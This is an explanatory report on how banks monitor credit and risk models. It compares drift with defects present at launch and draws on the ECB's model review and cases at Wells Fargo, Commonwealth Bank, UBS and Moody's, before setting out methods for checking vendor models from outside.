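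The 0.1 threshold is also the same regardless of how many loans a portfolio contains. Among 5,000 loans, a move from 50/30/20% to 40/30/30% is far too large to be due to chance. Among 50 loans, chance alone would produce an index that high about one time in five. A bank that applies the same threshold to all its portfolios will miss real changes in the largest and investigate chance variation in the smallest.

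Counting defaults is a better test of accuracy, but it is slow. A common definition of default is being 90 days behind on payments, so a new loan can hardly default in its first three months. Suppose the 130 defaults arrive evenly over the remaining nine months of the year. After six months the bank has seen 43 defaults instead of the expected 33. Even if the model is correct, a count that high would occur about one time in 20. That might justify a closer look, but a bank with 20 sound models should expect about one such result by chance. If the bank makes the 5,000 loans over a whole year, it must wait two years from the first loan for a full count.

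The test also needs a lot of loans. If defaults are 30% above the forecast, a bank needs about 5,000 loans with a 2% default rate for the excess to reach three standard deviations. If the default rate is 0.1%, as it might be for large companies, it needs about 100,000 borrowers. No bank has that many large corporate clients, so models for them can be badly wrong for a long time without failing a test.

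### Telling drift from a launch defect

A count of 130 defaults shows that the forecast was too low, but not when the error began. The bank has to check the earlier loans to find that out.

| Year of loans | Expected defaults | Actual, if the link changed recently | Actual, if the model was wrong from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 98 | 131 |
| Second | 100 | 104 | 127 |
| Third | 100 | 130 | 130 |

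Drift after launch cannot explain a 30% excess among the first loans, but a coding mistake or old data could. Developers often build a model on several years of past loans, and conditions may change before the model goes live. The model may then be wrong on its first day even if the code is exactly what they intended.

Staff can look for coding mistakes by working out the answers for real applications from the original documents and the written design, then comparing them with the live software's output. As with payments traced to a monitor, a small random sample is usually enough unless the mistake is rare. The bank can do this in the first week, without waiting for anybody to default. However, recalculation can't detect a changed link, because the software's output will still match the design.

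### Banks report worse models in the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic provides the broadest evidence of drift. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed banks about the pandemic's effect on their machine-learning models. According to *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), around 35% of the 26 banks reported a negative effect on performance. Together, the 26 held about 88% of UK bank assets.

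Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, write that the crisis caused both data drift and concept drift. Unemployment rose and lenders let mortgage borrowers postpone payments. Banks had to recalibrate traditional models as well as machine-learning ones, so drift is not limited to machine learning.

The survey did not measure how much worse the models became. A bank whose fraud filter raised a few more false alarms could give the same answer as one whose loan forecasts had become useless. The survey also took place about five months after Britain's first lockdown, when no loan made during the pandemic had a full year of results. To judge one-year credit models, banks must have relied on changed inputs, early signs such as missed payments, or judgement. Missed payments were unreliable because borrowers with permission to skip a payment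 didn't show up as late.

So the 35% might overstate or understate how many banks had models in trouble. Some of the other banks may have had robust models, and some may not yet have been able to tell whether theirs were. The Bank of England concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring and validation. That makes sense for inputs, which a bank can check daily, but a one-year default count still takes a year.

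### Overlays can hide the problem they correct

When the link between inputs and outcomes changes suddenly, a bank can't wait years for new data, so it often adjusts the model's output with an overlay. Suppose a loss-forecast model has learned from past recessions that defaults rise from 2% to 4% when unemployment doubles. Unemployment is now expected to double, but the government is paying part of people's wages. The bank thinks 3% is more realistic, so it subtracts one percentage point from the model's forecast.

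The overlay is a reasonable use of judgement, but it depends on a temporary policy and will make the forecast too low once the government stops paying. It therefore needs an agreed end, as a temporary increase in a limit does.

An overlay also makes drift harder to detect. Suppose the bank that counted 130 defaults instead of 100 adds 30% to its next forecast. If it again counts about 130, the published forecast looks accurate, although the underlying model is as wrong as before. If the link has returned to normal and only 100 people default, the adjusted forecast is 2.7 standard deviations too high, while the model alone is right. The bank can tell whether the underlying model is right only if it keeps both forecasts and tests each against the outcome.

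The same comparison shows when a bank should replace an overlay with a rebuilt model. If the model's own forecasts have been 30% too low for three years, and the adjusted forecasts have been about right, the bank has enough evidence to rebuild. Keeping the overlay would be cheaper, and managers may also like being able to change the forecast without a new validation, which is a reason to have someone outside the business approve each renewal.

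### What the ECB found in 65 banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks. From 2016 to 2021 it carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks to review the models they use to calculate their capital. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) counts more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe, but concludes that banks could keep using their models, some with restrictions.

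The restrictions, together with model changes the ECB approved, raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the amount the models covered. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and other positions, scaled by risk, and they determine how much capital it needs. At the basic minimum of 8%, this increase requires an extra €22 billion of capital.

The ECB's priority was to correct models that understated the capital a bank needed, so models that overstated it would have had less effect on the 12% increase. The increase is therefore not an estimate of how wrong the average model was.

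The ECB didn't publish a total for monitoring and validation findings, but the relevant categories add up to about 560, roughly a tenth of all findings.

| Subject | Findings |
|---|---|
| Regular review of estimates in credit models | 397 |
| Validation and internal backtesting of market-risk models | 91 |
| Validation of models for the risk that a trading partner defaults | 60 |
| Banks' validation functions in general | 14 |

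Another 159 findings concerned the backtesting that capital rules require for market-risk models, mostly how banks calculated the daily profits and losses for those tests. Including these findings would bring the share to about 12%.

About 42% of the 397 findings about regular reviews were severe, compared with about a third of all findings on credit models. Some banks' review procedures didn't require them to compare predictions with outcomes. Others had set no threshold at which a bad result would lead to action, or hadn't decided who would fix the model and by when, so they could count 130 defaults in the example above and do nothing about it.

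Most of the other findings concerned design and data. For consumer and small-business loans, the largest group, with 334 findings, concerned how banks calculated past losses on defaulted loans. Every investigation that examined this calculation found something wrong with it. A model built on incorrect loss records is wrong from the day it launches, so the review seems to suggest that original mistakes are more common than drift.

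The ECB's findings don't establish whether the models drifted or were wrong from the start. Its inspectors mainly compared the models with the rules, so they were likely to find design faults and miss drift. The ECB also acknowledges that some findings arose because national supervisors had previously interpreted the rules differently or given little guidance. In those cases the standard had changed, so a bank could have built its model correctly under the old one.

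### Wells Fargo finds the error but not the harm

Wells Fargo used software to decide which struggling homeowners qualified for a mortgage modification, easier terms that might let them keep their homes. For some borrowers in foreclosure, the software overstated the lawyers' fees.

According to the bank's 2018 filing, quoted in Class Law Group's *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*, the original error lasted from 13 April 2010 to 2 October 2015, when the bank corrected it. A wider review then found related errors between 15 March 2010 and 30 April 2018. Such exact start dates suggest that somebody set up or changed the software incorrectly, since drift seldom begins on a particular day.

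In August 2018 Wells Fargo said it had wrongly refused or failed to offer mortgage modifications to about 625 customers, and that about 400 of these cases had ended in foreclosure (News 9, *Wells Fargo*, 2018). By November the count had risen to 870 customers and about 545 foreclosures (Fortune, 2018).

An error in a fee can make someone lose their house because the tool made yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a lender adds unpaid fees to the loan and approves a modification only if the new monthly payment is at most $1,240. A borrower who owes $259,000 over 30 years at 4% would pay $1,237 a month and qualify. If the software overstates the fees by $2,000, the payment appears to be $1,246 and the lender refuses. For most borrowers an extra $9 a month wouldn't change the decision, so someone looking only at the average effect could easily conclude that the error was harmless.

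Wells Fargo's calculation error came to light in 2013, after about three years, according to the credit-union trade association NAFCU's summary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2022 order against the bank. The bank decided that the error had not affected borrowers' ability to get loan modifications, and did not recognise the harm until March 2018.

The bank could have settled the question in 2013 by running the refused applications again with the correct fees. Waiting for outcomes would not have helped, because when a lender wrongly refuses a modification and the borrower then loses the home, the records show a borrower who couldn't pay, and the tool appears to have been right. The lender never sees whether the borrower could have kept up with modified payments, just as it never sees whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid a loan.

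The 2022 order refers to thousands of mortgage borrowers and at least $195 million in compensation, according to *Wells Fargo Hit With $3.7B Fine From CFPB* (2022). These figures also cover people whom the bank charged the wrong fees, so they don't show that the count of 870 was too low. The rest of the $3.7 billion mostly concerned other matters, including car loans and deposit accounts.

### Commonwealth Bank sets the rent to zero

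Commonwealth Bank's error was present from launch. In July 2011 the bank introduced an automated system for personal overdrafts, which let customers spend more than they have in their accounts, up to a limit. The system was supposed to subtract an applicant's expenses from their income to see what they could afford to repay.

For some applicants, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's (CBA) lending model replaced declared housing costs with $0 and declared living expenses with a standard figure that was sometimes much lower. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates consumer lending, reported in *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties and will write off $2.5 million* (2016) that by September 2015 the bank had approved 9,577 people it should have declined and given another 1,152 too high a limit.

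An applicant who earns $4,000 a month, pays $1,500 in rent and spends $2,600 on everything else is $100 short every month. If the calculator leaves out the rent and replaces the other spending with a standard living cost of $1,400, it shows $2,600 to spare. Some of the real customers had declared expenses on their application forms that were greater than their income.

The bank's controls missed this error for more than four years. Clive van Horen, the executive responsible for retail products, told a public inquiry into Australian banking that the bank had several controls that should normally have caught it. Once staff found the error, they fixed it in 17 days, according to Mandurah Mail's *CBA took 4 years to discover program error*.

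Commonwealth Bank (2016) stresses that the error affected fewer than 2% of its overdraft customers. This small share helps to explain why nobody noticed the error. Suppose 2% of normal customers default, compared with 10% of customers the bank approved by mistake. If the mistaken approvals make up 2% of all customers, the overall default rate is 2.16% instead of 2%. Among 500,000 customers, that is 800 extra defaults, which is far too many to be chance, but the bank would need a very precise forecast to see that the rate was too high. Like Metro Bank, Commonwealth Bank had no fault-free period to use for comparison.

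A PSI on housing costs might have caught the error if the baseline had come from the application forms. Say 10% of applicants declare no housing costs, perhaps because they live with their parents, and the calculator uses $0 for 30%. Comparing the forms with the calculator gives an index of 0.27, which is a major change. Using live data as the baseline means assuming that the system was right when it went live. If the bank had used the calculator's first month, the share given $0 would have been 30% throughout, and the index would have stayed near zero for four years.

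An internal review found the error. ASIC says the bank reported it voluntarily, but also that the report followed an ASIC surveillance, so the regulator's attention may have prompted the review. The bank may also have had an earlier warning. Gerard Brody, the head of a consumer group, told SHINE that his group had complained to the bank "a couple of years ago" about lax checks on overdrafts. The group may not have known about the programming error, but the bank could have found it by recalculating a few of the cases behind the complaint.

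The bank paid $180,000 in penalties without admitting guilt and wrote off about $2.5 million, or about $230 per affected customer. The repair cost the bank little, but some customers had spent years with debt they couldn't afford, which the bank could have required them to repay at any time.

### Is drift rarer, or just harder to see?

Public enforcement cases about models that drifted seem to be much rarer than cases about models that were wrong from the start, partly because an error present at launch is easier to prove. Commonwealth Bank could correct the calculator, run the old applications again and count 9,577 mistaken approvals. If a model drifts, there is no correct version to run. A regulator would first have to decide how accurate the forecast should have been after conditions changed, and the bank could reasonably disagree.

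The victims also differ. When a loan model drifts and approves too many bad risks, the bank loses money, and its supervisor can respond privately by requiring more capital. The ECB's published results, for example, don't name the banks behind individual findings. When software refuses a loan modification to someone who qualifies, a customer needs to be compensated and there is usually a consumer law to enforce.

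Launch defects may also last longer, which makes them more visible even if they arise no more often. Suppose ten serious launch defects and ten serious cases of drift arise at banks every year. If a launch defect lasts five years and a case of drift lasts one, an examiner who looks at a random moment will find about 50 launch defects and ten cases of drift. The launch defects will also have had longer to harm people.

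But serious drift might really be unusual, especially if most systems that make decisions about customers are simple. Banks routinely check for drift, so they may catch most of it before it does much damage. Simple tools are also less exposed to it. Commonwealth Bank's calculator subtracted expenses from income, and that calculation doesn't go out of date, although the standard living costs it used could.

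Drift is probably not rare, since about a third of the banks in the pandemic survey noticed it within a few months. The survey doesn't show whether serious drift is rare, because it didn't measure how bad the deterioration was. Banks could find out from their own records if, each time they repaired a model, they noted whether the fault had been there at launch and how long it had lasted.

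## What do examiners find when a bank cannot see inside its model?

Commonwealth Bank could look inside its overdraft calculator, correct the faulty step and rerun the old applications. Many banks can't do this with the models they use. A vendor may sell a credit score but keep the code and data secret. A bank may also have the code for a model that combines so many inputs that nobody can say why it refused a particular applicant. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor may be able to replace it without asking the bank.

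One product can have all of these problems, but they need different remedies. Access to the code would end the secrecy, but it might do little to help a bank explain the model, and it wouldn't help for long if the vendor soon changed the model.

### UBS trusts the top rating

Before 2008, banks relied heavily on one kind of outside model, the credit rating. Rating agencies such as Moody's estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond and express that estimate as a grade, with AAA the highest. The Swiss bank UBS wrote down its holdings by about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. Roughly half of that came from AAA-rated slices of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs).

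A CDO pools bonds, in this case mostly backed by American mortgages, and sells claims on the pool in slices. Losses hit the lowest slice first and reach the top one, called "super senior", only after wiping out everything below it. UBS held about $50 billion of these super senior slices when the crisis began, and its staff considered them almost free of risk. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), they treated a AAA rating on a CDO like one on a government or company bond, although the lower slices that protect a super senior one can be wiped out quite suddenly in a falling market.

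Because of this rating, the bank's value-at-risk (VaR) model treated the slices as adding no risk, so they dropped out of key internal reports. Senior managers also saw only net positions, which left out anything the bank counted as hedged, even if the hedge covered just the first 2% to 4% of losses. The magazine CFO attributes this thin protection to confidence in the AAA ratings as well.

Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of super senior slices and buys protection against the first 3% of losses, or $30 million. Its net report then shows no exposure. UBS wrote down its super senior slices by $21.7 billion, about 43% of the $50 billion it held. If the bank's slices lost the same share of their value, the loss would be $430 million. The protection would cover $30 million, and the bank would lose the other $400 million on a position its managers couldn't see in the net report.

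UBS had put together many of these CDOs itself, so secrecy doesn't explain the failure. Its staff could have tested the rating with a simple calculation on a pool of 100 equal bonds, assuming that a defaulted bond pays nothing and that the top slice loses money once more than 20 bonds default.

| | Bonds default independently | Bonds depend on one housing market |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a housing slump in a year | not applicable | 10% |
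| Chance that a bond defaults in a normal year | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that a bond defaults in a slump | not applicable | 32% |
| Average chance of default | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the top slice loses money | about 1 in 50 million | about 1 in 10 |

The average bond is equally risky in both columns, but the top slice is safe only if the bonds don't fail together. A validator can explore this on a spreadsheet without seeing the rating agency's code. Griffin and Tang cite research that found CDO valuations depended on a high degree of confidence in inputs of this kind.

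But the calculation would have helped only if UBS had taken the slump seriously, and the bank had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. Its systems also held too little data on the underlying loans, such as the years they were made. After another part of the bank lost money on similar securities, UBS's internal auditors told a senior risk committee that CDO slices could fail suddenly. The committee asked for a closer look at the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. UBS's analysts were publishing gloomy research on subprime mortgages, but they didn't expect AAA securities to suffer either.

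Much of this account comes from UBS. Its general counsel and internal auditors prepared the bank's report to the regulator, with help from outside lawyers and accountants, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The Swiss regulator made its own inquiries and confirmed the bank's findings, but it also had an interest in how the events were explained, because supervisors had missed the danger too. It concluded that nobody could have foreseen how the crisis would play out. That conclusion is more generous than the regulator's own evidence supports, since some of UBS's competitors had begun to cut their exposure in the third quarter of 2006.

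### Moody's finds a bug and keeps quiet

UBS read too much into a rating. In a smaller case at about the same time, a programming error produced wrong ratings for securities called constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs). Their issuers sold insurance on company debt, much as JPMorgan's London traders later did, and used leverage to multiply the bet. They promised investors two percentage points a year above the interbank interest rate.

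Moody's built a new model for these notes and gave the first of them its top rating in September 2006. A report by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2010), describes what happened next.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2007 | A Moody's analyst looks into why an investment bank's model gives different results, and finds a coding error in Moody's model |
| 12 February 2007 | Moody's corrects the code but leaves the existing ratings alone |
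| 27 April 2007 | A rating committee votes against downgrades, partly to protect the firm's reputation |
| January 2008 | The committee starts to downgrade the notes and cites market conditions |
| 20 May 2008 | The Financial Times reveals the error |

The error had raised the model's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches (steps on the rating scale) for notes from 11 issuers, with a face value of just under $1 billion. One committee member wrote in an email that they would rather accept gentler assumptions than allow "a hint that the model has a bug".

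Moody's found the error within about four months of the first rating, faster than most launch defects in this field are found. But investors only learned of it another 16 months later, from a newspaper. A clause requiring Moody's to announce changes to its model might have helped, but people willing to break their own firm's rules to hide the error might have ignored the clause too.

Investors could have built their own model from the terms of the deal, as the investment bank did. Even without a model, they could have compared the rating with the yield. The super senior slices at UBS paid very little because buyers considered them safe, while the CPDOs had the same top rating and paid two percentage points over the benchmark. Part of the difference may have compensated buyers for taking on something new and hard to resell, but a gap that large should have prompted questions.

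Later in 2008 Moody's found another coding error, this time in the model it used to monitor CPDOs after rating them. Moody's put €854 million of notes under review, according to the trade article *CPDOs under review as Moody’s announces further error*.

### Lenders that can't explain a refusal

A lender that builds its own machine-learning model can inspect every line of code and still not know why the model rejected an applicant. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific and accurate reasons. In the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), examiners describe car lenders whose models used, in some cases, more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had not checked whether their method for selecting the reasons they gave applicants produced the right ones.

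A lender can check the reason it gives for a refusal without seeing inside the model. Suppose it refuses anyone with an estimated 5% or higher chance of default, and the model gives an applicant 7%. The refusal letter gives a short credit history as the reason. Staff rerun the application with a longer history, changing nothing else, and the estimate falls only to 6.8%. With lower card balances instead, it falls to 4%. The balances mattered more, and an applicant who believed the letter would spend years building up a credit history and still be refused.

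The test becomes less reliable with more inputs, because many of them are correlated. If staff give a 22-year-old a 20-year credit history, the altered applicant couldn't exist, and the model's output may mean little. It is safer to change related inputs together and compare the result with those of real applicants who resemble the altered one.

The number of inputs also makes it hard to tell whether the model is using a stand-in for race or sex. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs, and any pair might identify a group even if no single input does. The car lenders had no adequate process for reviewing inputs before using them, and they kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, however slightly.

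CFPB examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants at credit card lenders. They then used open-source software to generate alternative models with the same type of algorithm as the lenders' models. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the gap substantially while predicting about as well. The examiners made progress on a complex model by comparing its results with those of other models, without needing a full explanation of how it worked. Lenders would still have to test the alternatives on new applicants before relying on them.

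These findings don't show how common the problems are, because the CFPB chose which lenders to examine and writes "institutions" even where a finding concerns only one. The instruction to search for less discriminatory models reflects the bureau's policy in January 2025, whereas the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation.

### Who is allowed to examine the vendor?

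*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how American financial regulators oversee AI. In it, the OCC reports 17 "matters requiring attention" related to AI since its 2020 fiscal year. The OCC also reviewed AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023, and made recommendations but issued no matters requiring attention. Many of the banks managed their AI models satisfactorily. But some had classed the models as low risk, which can mean less frequent review, and all seven gave only limited information about how they tested for bias.

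The count of 17 is hard to interpret because regulators use "AI-related" loosely. The CFPB's AI-related enforcement cases include a 2022 action, presumably the one against Bank of America. The filter in the Bank of America case checked just three indicators, so understanding it did not require seeing inside a complex model.

The clearest gap GAO found concerns credit unions, the member-owned lenders that the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises. Federal banking agencies can examine certain services that a vendor performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The NCUA has no such power, although credit unions generally buy AI systems because they can't afford to build them. In 2015, GAO asked Congress to consider granting the NCUA this power, but Congress had not done so by February 2025.

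The NCUA's guidance on managing models covered only those for interest-rate risk, but its officials told GAO that credit unions were by then using models in most of their financial decisions. The agency wrote to one credit union about an AI-driven programme that approved loans instantly without steps such as verifying income.

The NCUA's chairman warned that examining vendors might reduce the quality and quantity of the services they offer credit unions. This could happen, particularly with small vendors that would find an examination expensive. But bank supervisors can already examine vendors, so the warning would be more persuasive with an example of a vendor that stopped serving banks because of it.

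### What supervisors expect of a bank that buys a model

In the 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand how the vendor designed the model, what data it used and how well the model performs. The bank or an outside party should validate the product. The bank should then monitor it, compare its outputs with outcomes, and document and justify any changes the bank makes to suit its business.

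A bank can do most of this without the code, but it will struggle to understand the model's design and data if the vendor refuses to describe them. The agencies don't say what the bank should do in that case. Their section on vendors also doesn't mention advance notice of changes or a fallback. Since the guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI, it gives a bank little to cite when negotiating with an AI developer.

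The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, reviewed selected banks in mid-2024. Its *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) describes the good practices it found. Vendors were often reluctant to disclose their training data or algorithms, so banks were exploring extra testing, backup systems, staff training, and contracts that would give them audit rights and require vendors to notify them when adding AI to an existing product. The word "exploring" suggests that even banks with good practices hadn't settled on an answer. Because the review set out to collect good practices, it can't show how many banks lacked them.

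In October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines that hold all financial institutions accountable for the AI they use, including AI from outside suppliers (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). The draft called for institutions to test AI on their own data, and to test more where the vendor discloses too little (Mondaq, *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*). The oversight requirements take effect in October 2027 and the controls on development and use a year later (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

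Accountability gives a bank a reason to ask for information, but doesn't oblige the vendor to provide it. If every large vendor refuses, the bank has to do without the product or find ways to monitor it from outside.

### How to monitor a model from outside

The cheapest method is to run a fixed set of test cases through the model on a schedule. For example, a bank could send the same past loan applications to a vendor every month and record the estimated chance of default for each.

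| Applicant | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| B | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| C | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

Somebody changed the model between February and March, whether or not the vendor announced it. The bank would now refuse applicant B with a cut-off of 5%. The bank can find out whether the change is an improvement before it has refused hundreds of similar applicants.

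This method misses any error that was already there in January, because it only detects changes in the model's answers. It can also miss changes that affect few people. If a change affects one applicant in 1,000, a random set of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no affected applicants, so the bank should deliberately add unusual cases. Generative AI can give different answers to the same question, so the bank has to run each case several times and decide beforehand how much variation is acceptable. Some of the banks in Singapore's review built test sets for this from their own records, for example by having experts write good summaries of customer complaints. A bank can use such a set to monitor its current model and to judge a possible replacement.

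A simpler comparison model can reveal errors that were present from the start. The bank might build one from ten inputs and its own loan history, then examine the applicants on whom the two models disagree most. If the vendor's model estimates a 2% chance of default and the simple one 6%, either could be wrong, but the bank knows to check that applicant's file. The Moody's error came to light this way. The method fails when both models share a mistake. UBS had VaR, stress tests and several other measures, but all of them relied on the same optimistic view of AAA securities, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were accurate.

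A bank can track outcomes without the vendor's cooperation, but this is slow, as with any credit model, and can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. It works least well for rare disasters. In the CDO example, the top slice had about a one-in-ten chance of a loss each year if the bonds depended on one housing market. A bank that held such slices would still have a 59% chance of going five years without a loss, and by then its managers would probably feel sure of the rating.

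A contract can require the vendor to give notice of changes, ideally with time to test the new version before the old one disappears. Notice will not cover mistakes the vendor doesn't know about, changes it considers too small to mention, or changes by its suppliers. The Moody's case shows that a firm may also keep quiet about an error it knows about. The bank should keep running its fixed cases even if the contract promises notice.

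A fallback limits the damage once the bank has lost confidence in the model, but it doesn't detect problems. It might be an older scoring model or a return to manual decisions. Banks tend to overestimate how well their fallback will work until they try it. If a lender receives 2,000 applications a day and has ten loan officers who can each handle 20 a day, its manual fallback covers a tenth of the work. A one-day trial would expose the problem. UBS's fallback was to sell assets. Its staff believed they could sell $50 billion of super senior slices at short notice, and other AAA securities in the bank's liquidity reserve within a month at an acceptable price. They could do neither, and the bank wrote down the reserve by almost $2 billion.

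If a bank could afford only two of these methods, fixed test cases and outcome tracking would be a sensible choice for ordinary lending. Both are cheap and don't depend on the vendor's honesty, and the test cases give quick results while the bank waits for loan outcomes. For a model that estimates rare losses, a comparison model with different assumptions would be a better use of the money, because the bank can't safely wait for the outcomes.

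### Why vendors say no, and what a small bank can do

Vendors have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy a model that took years to build. Criminals who knew how a fraud model worked could stay just inside its limits. Likewise, a bank that knows a rating formula can design a security that only just earns the top grade. Training data may also include personal information that the vendor has no right to share.

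These are good arguments against publishing a model, but weaker ones against letting an independent expert examine it under a confidentiality agreement. They hardly apply to disclosing the date of the last change, the vendor's own test results or a list of known weaknesses. If a vendor refuses to provide even these, the bank has to take a lot on trust.

A large bank can insist on contract terms because the vendor wants its business. A credit union that is one of 400 similar customers brings in perhaps a quarter of a percent of the vendor's revenue, so it usually has to accept the standard contract. It also can't learn much about the model's accuracy from its own data. If it makes 300 loans a year and the model predicts that 2% will default, it expects six defaults. If the true risk is 30% higher, it should expect about eight, but it would see eight or more in roughly a quarter of years even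 if the model were correct.

Small lenders could solve much of this by pooling their results. Twenty such lenders with 6,000 loans between them would expect 120 defaults and see about 156, too large a difference to be chance in a normal year. They could also share the cost of an expert review. A $400,000 review would cost each of the 400 customers $1,000, and the vendor would have to open its model to only one outsider. But all 400 would then depend on the same reviewer, so each should still run a few test cases of its own.

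## Which practices caught the failures, and how long did they take?

Moody's found its coding error within about four months because another firm's model produced a different result. Most of the other faults lasted longer. The table lists the 15 faults with usable dates, from the fastest caught to the slowest. It omits UBS because the bank's trust in AAA ratings didn't become a fault on any particular day.

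The delay runs from the start of the fault until someone able to fix it recognised it. Where managers knew of a problem but dismissed it, the delay runs until it became clear they were wrong. U.S. Bank set its caps deliberately, so its delay runs until an examiner found them. TD also excluded payments deliberately, and its delay runs until the bank learned how much it was missing.

| Fault | Began | First known warning | Recognised | Delay | What revealed it |
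|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's VaR model | 30 Jan 2012 | Feb 2012 | 10 May 2012 | 101 days | Heavy losses |
| Moody's coding error | Sept 2006 | None | Jan 2007 | 4 months | Another firm's model |
| Bank of America's fraud filter | 28 Sept 2020 | Sept 2020 | March 2021 | 5 to 6 months | Customer complaints, probably |
| JPMorgan's derivative prices | Jan 2012 | None | By 13 July 2012 | Up to 6 months | Counterparty disputes |
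| SVB's deposit assumption | April 2022 | Limit breaches since 2017 | March 2023 | 11 months | Run on the bank |
| Credit Suisse's Archegos exposure | April 2020 | April 2020 | March 2021 | 11 months | Client's default |
| Citigroup's missing order block | Unclear | Aug 2020 | 2 May 2022 | At least 20 months | The mistaken order |
| Metro Bank's missing accounts | 6 June 2016 | Second half of 2017 | 17 April 2019 | 34 months | Unrelated upgrade |
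| National Australia Bank's VaR figures | About 2001 | About 2001 | Jan 2004 | About 3 years | Junior staff |
| Commonwealth Bank's calculator | July 2011 | Possibly 2014 | About Sept 2015 | About 50 months | Internal review |
| JPMorgan's trade surveillance | 2014 | None | June 2021 | About 7 years | Connecting a new exchange |
| Wells Fargo's fee error | 13 April 2010 | 2013 | March 2018 | Nearly 8 years | Internal review, probably |
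| TD's mislabelled wires | About 2013 | None | July 2023 | About 10 years | Bank staff |
| U.S. Bank's alert caps | 2004 | 2005 | Feb 2014 | About 10 years | Supervisor |
| TD's excluded payments | 2012 or earlier | 2012 | 2023 | At least 11 years | System replacement |

The median delay is about three years. Six faults came to light within a year and the other nine took at least 20 months.

How quickly a failure was caught seems to have depended less on the quality of the bank's checks than on who was harmed and whether they could tell. In all of the six fast cases except Moody's, somebody lost money or access to it within months and could see that something was wrong. JPMorgan's trading partners wanted their collateral, and Bank of America's customers couldn't get their benefits. Of the nine slow cases, five involved monitoring for crime or market manipulation, where missing something usually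 costs the bank nothing that day. Two more involved calculators at Wells Fargo and Commonwealth Bank, where customers were harmed but couldn't see the calculation.

JPMorgan had used its faulty new VaR model for 71 days when the portfolio lost about $400 million in one day. Even after that loss, it kept using the model for another 30 days.

The surveillance gaps at JPMorgan also continued after staff found them. According to the trade news site Banking Dive, the OCC dated the bank's failings from 2014 to 2023, and staff found the gaps in 2021. Compliance Week's *JPMorgan fined $348M by OCC, Fed over trade surveillance lapses* reports that the bank had "self-identified" the missing data, but it did so seven years after the failings began.

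### Was there a warning?

In ten of the 15 cases, staff, customers, auditors or another measure had pointed to the problem before the bank recognised it. Four cases (Moody's, TD's wires, and JPMorgan's prices and surveillance) had no known earlier warning. The remaining case, Commonwealth Bank, is uncertain because the consumer group that complained may not have known about the programming error.

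In six of the ten cases with a warning, the fault continued for at least a year after it. At Metro, staff raised concerns 13 to 18 months after launch, and it took another 16 to 21 months to find the cause, so about half of the delay came after the warning. In April 2016, before the system went live, the committee responsible for financial crime had discussed rejected records and wanted to know "how much can we ignore/remediate", according to the Financial Conduct Authority.

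The delay also made the repair slower. About 1.2 million transactions had gone unmonitored each month, and Metro did not finish reviewing them until March 2022. The review took almost as long as finding the error had.

If the 15 cases were a random sample, the true share with an earlier warning would lie between 38% and 88%. We can therefore conclude that ignored warnings are common in published cases, but not that they are twice as common as faults that gave no warning. The figures for what revealed each fault are even less certain. Three of the 15 came to light through work on another system or a replacement, so the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 48%.

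The cases aren't a random sample, and they aren't independent, since three come from JPMorgan and two from TD. Regulators have a reason to look for ignored warnings, because a firm that knew about a problem usually deserves a larger penalty, but an order may leave out a warning that wasn't needed to support the charge. The count of ten could therefore be too high or too low.

### What 700,000 losses show

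Delays were shorter in a much larger dataset. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), in *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, studied more than 700,000 operational losses at 74 large banks between 2002 and 2017. Operational losses come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. The banks report those above €20,000 anonymously to a shared database.

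On average, 251 days passed between an event and its discovery, and another 184 days before the loss appeared in the accounts. Metro's 34 months were about four times the average time to discovery.

| Type of loss | Average days to discovery |
|---|---|
| Improper business practices | 566 |
| Internal fraud | 299 |
| Transactions and process management | 254 |
| Employee-related | 165 |
| External fraud | 117 |
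| Technology and infrastructure | 77 |
| Disasters | 60 |

The 77-day figure for technology covers system failures and power cuts, which people notice at once, so it is not evidence that banks find software faults quickly. A model that runs smoothly but gives wrong answers would more often count as a processing failure or a badly designed product, and banks took much longer to discover those.

The averages also differ widely between regions, from 146 days in North America to 403 in Western Europe and 486 in Eastern Europe. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that different approaches to supervision may play a role. The regional averages can't establish this, because banks may also differ in what they count as the date of an event.

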